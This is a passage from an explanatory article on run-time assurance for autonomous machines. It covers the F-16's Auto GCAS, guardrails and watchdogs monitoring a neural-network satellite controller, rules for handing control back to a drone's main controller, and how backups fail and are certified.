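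Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human as the main controller. Its computer continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It always uses this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

The recovery uses much less than the 9 g the student was pulling when he passed out. By the pull-out formula used for the China Airlines dive, an aircraft diving at 45° and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres at 5 g and 230 at 9 g. But a harder pull could injure the pilot or make him pass out again. Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the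 system's acceptance.

The designers based the timing on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would have just scraped the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds, reasoning that an alert pilot would already have reacted by then. The student's aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so in 1.5 seconds it would have lost at least 1,350 feet.

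Waiting this long keeps Auto GCAS's false alarms low. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Auto GCAS does not protect against ground collision during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high.

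The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that the system can save an aircraft, because the pilot was unconscious. It does not show how often the system succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98% reliable, but that figure does not distinguish failures to prevent a collision from needless pull-ups, which have very different consequences.

### Averting the danger or finishing the mission

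Auto GCAS averts a collision and then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues call this a recovery guardrail in their October 2026 framework for spacecraft autonomy. A reversionary guardrail switches to a simpler controller that can also complete the mission. If a satellite's main controller fails, a recovery backup might turn the solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions, while a reversionary backup would continue observing using fixed rules. The reversionary backup is more useful, but engineers have more to verify because it performs more functions.

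The limits a guardrail can enforce also depend on where engineers can install it. Different companies may supply different layers of a spacecraft's control software, and a guardrail that can change only the waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

Hobbs and colleagues tested their framework on a small satellite in orbit. A neural network controlled the direction of a sensor, which had to stay within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° from the Sun. As the Sun moved towards the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30° off target, but it never came within 45° of the Sun. The network had learned a trade-off in training that in effect made the pointing requirement a soft limit and the Sun requirement a hard one.

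A separate program, called an AI watchdog in the framework, predicted from the network's internal activity whether both requirements would be met. Its score began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor went off target. The drop was a useful warning but would have been a poor trigger for a takeover, because the network was behaving correctly. A score that combines a hard limit with a soft one does not show which is at risk. It would be safer for the watchdog to alert the operators and for a monitor that checks only the Sun limit to control the switch.

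The flight is one test, and Hobbs and colleagues left their analysis of the guardrail's performance to future work, so the flight is better evidence about the network and watchdog than about takeovers. Ground testing is still just as important. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with other spacecraft hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in the pointing commands and discovered that the network was sending them too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

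### Giving control back

The simplest rule returns control as soon as the reason for the takeover is gone. Suppose the drone reaches its 14.5-metre takeover distance at 10 metres per second, and this time the brakes respond at once. The distance to the boundary and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, but the allowance for the delay shrinks too, so the drone gains 0.8 metres of spare distance per second. After a tenth of a second it has 8 centimetres to spare, and the main controller takes over again. At that speed the drone uses up the 8 centimetres in less than a hundredth of a second. Control then switches rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which can wear out actuators and jolt passengers.

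The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for taking control and returning it. The backup might take over when the drone has no spare distance and return control when it has 5 metres to spare. The backup also has to move the drone away from the boundary. If it only brakes, the drone will stop 2 metres from the boundary and hover there until its battery runs down, because it never reaches the threshold for returning control.

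Desai and colleagues formally require that, from every safe state, the backup eventually bring the robot into an inner region from which no sequence of commands can take it out of the safe region within two checking periods. The main controller therefore keeps control for at least one period after resuming. One period may be only a fraction of a second, so a designer may still want a wider gap between the limit at which the backup takes over and the limit at which the main controller resumes. The gap was very wide for a surveillance drone's battery. The backup landed the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a landing, and the main controller could resume only above 85%.

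Returning control to the main controller promptly improves performance. On one test course, the drone took 24 seconds with the backup controller alone and 14 seconds with switching in both directions. It took 10 seconds with the main controller alone, but sometimes collided.

A faulty main controller will soon cause the same danger again, even if it regains control far from the boundary. Before returning control, the system can check that the sensors agree and that the original fault has gone. It can also have the main controller compute commands without sending them, and test whether the monitor would have accepted them. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that keep the backup in control for a fixed time, until the machine reaches a particular condition, or until a person has assessed the problem. Auto GCAS returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot may still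 be unconscious, so the system has to be ready to act again.

Repeated takeovers suggest a lasting fault, and a lock-out rule can then keep the backup in control until the machine lands. The rule should not be too strict. In 104 hours of simulated flight, Desai and colleagues counted 109 takeovers, yet the main controller was in control more than 96% of the time. Locking out the main controller after the first takeover would have ended a mission about once an hour.

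Returning control to the main controller must not reset a violation budget, and neither must restarting the computer. Suppose the drone may brake harder than 4 m/s² for a total of 5 seconds per flight. Stopping from 10 m/s at 6 m/s² takes about 1.67 seconds, so the budget covers only three such stops, however long the main controller flies normally between them.

When less than 1.7 seconds of the hard-braking budget remain, the backup can no longer guarantee a full stop at 6, so the takeover distance must grow again, reaching 14.5 metres when the budget is empty. The system must make this change before the drone next approaches the boundary. If it waited until the budget ran out with the drone 12 metres away at full speed, the drone would already be outside its recoverable set. After landing, the record of hard braking should also keep the drone grounded until someone has inspected the motors,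 much as a helicopter engine needs inspection after emergency power.

### When the backup fails

Desai and colleagues proved that their design keeps a robot safe if each program runs on schedule. In the 104 simulated hours, however, their drone crashed 34 times, each time because the operating system did not run the backup soon enough after the monitor signalled the switch. At 10 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the takeover distance. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, but they did not test one in the simulations.

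A backup that acts on false data can be dangerous. If the F-16's inertial navigation failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own sensors and software and does not act if a supporting system has failed. The pilot then has no protection and needs to know it. If a controller may fly closer to a limit only because a backup is available, that permission should end when the backup becomes unavailable.

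A backup that plans its manoeuvres during operation may fail to find a safe plan. Hobbs and colleagues describe a solution in which the monitor checks every new plan before the machine relies on it. If the backup finds no new safe plan, the machine follows the last one that passed, which ends in a condition the machine can maintain. This allows an untrusted program to serve as the backup, but the monitor's model of the machine has to be accurate.

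Two backups can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at once. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, so it avoids the ground even if the aircraft leaves the area. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

These failures limit how unreliable the main controller can be. Commercial aviation allows the most serious failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a main controller got into danger once every 100 hours and its backup succeeded 98% of the time, the aircraft would crash about once every 5,000 hours. To meet the aviation standard with the same main controller, the backup could fail at most once in 10 million takeovers. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence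 in the main controller.

F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM, is the standard for such systems on unmanned aircraft. It grew out of work on certifying Simplex designs, and its architecture allows several recovery functions, with a switch to choose between them. By June 2022, when Hobbs and colleagues revised their survey, ASTM had produced a second version that made it possible to use filters as well. ASTM revises its standards, so a manufacturer has to check which edition is in force. The survey describes one approach to certification in which engineers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the backup and the switch. The 34 simulated crashes are a reason to also verify the operating system that runs these components.
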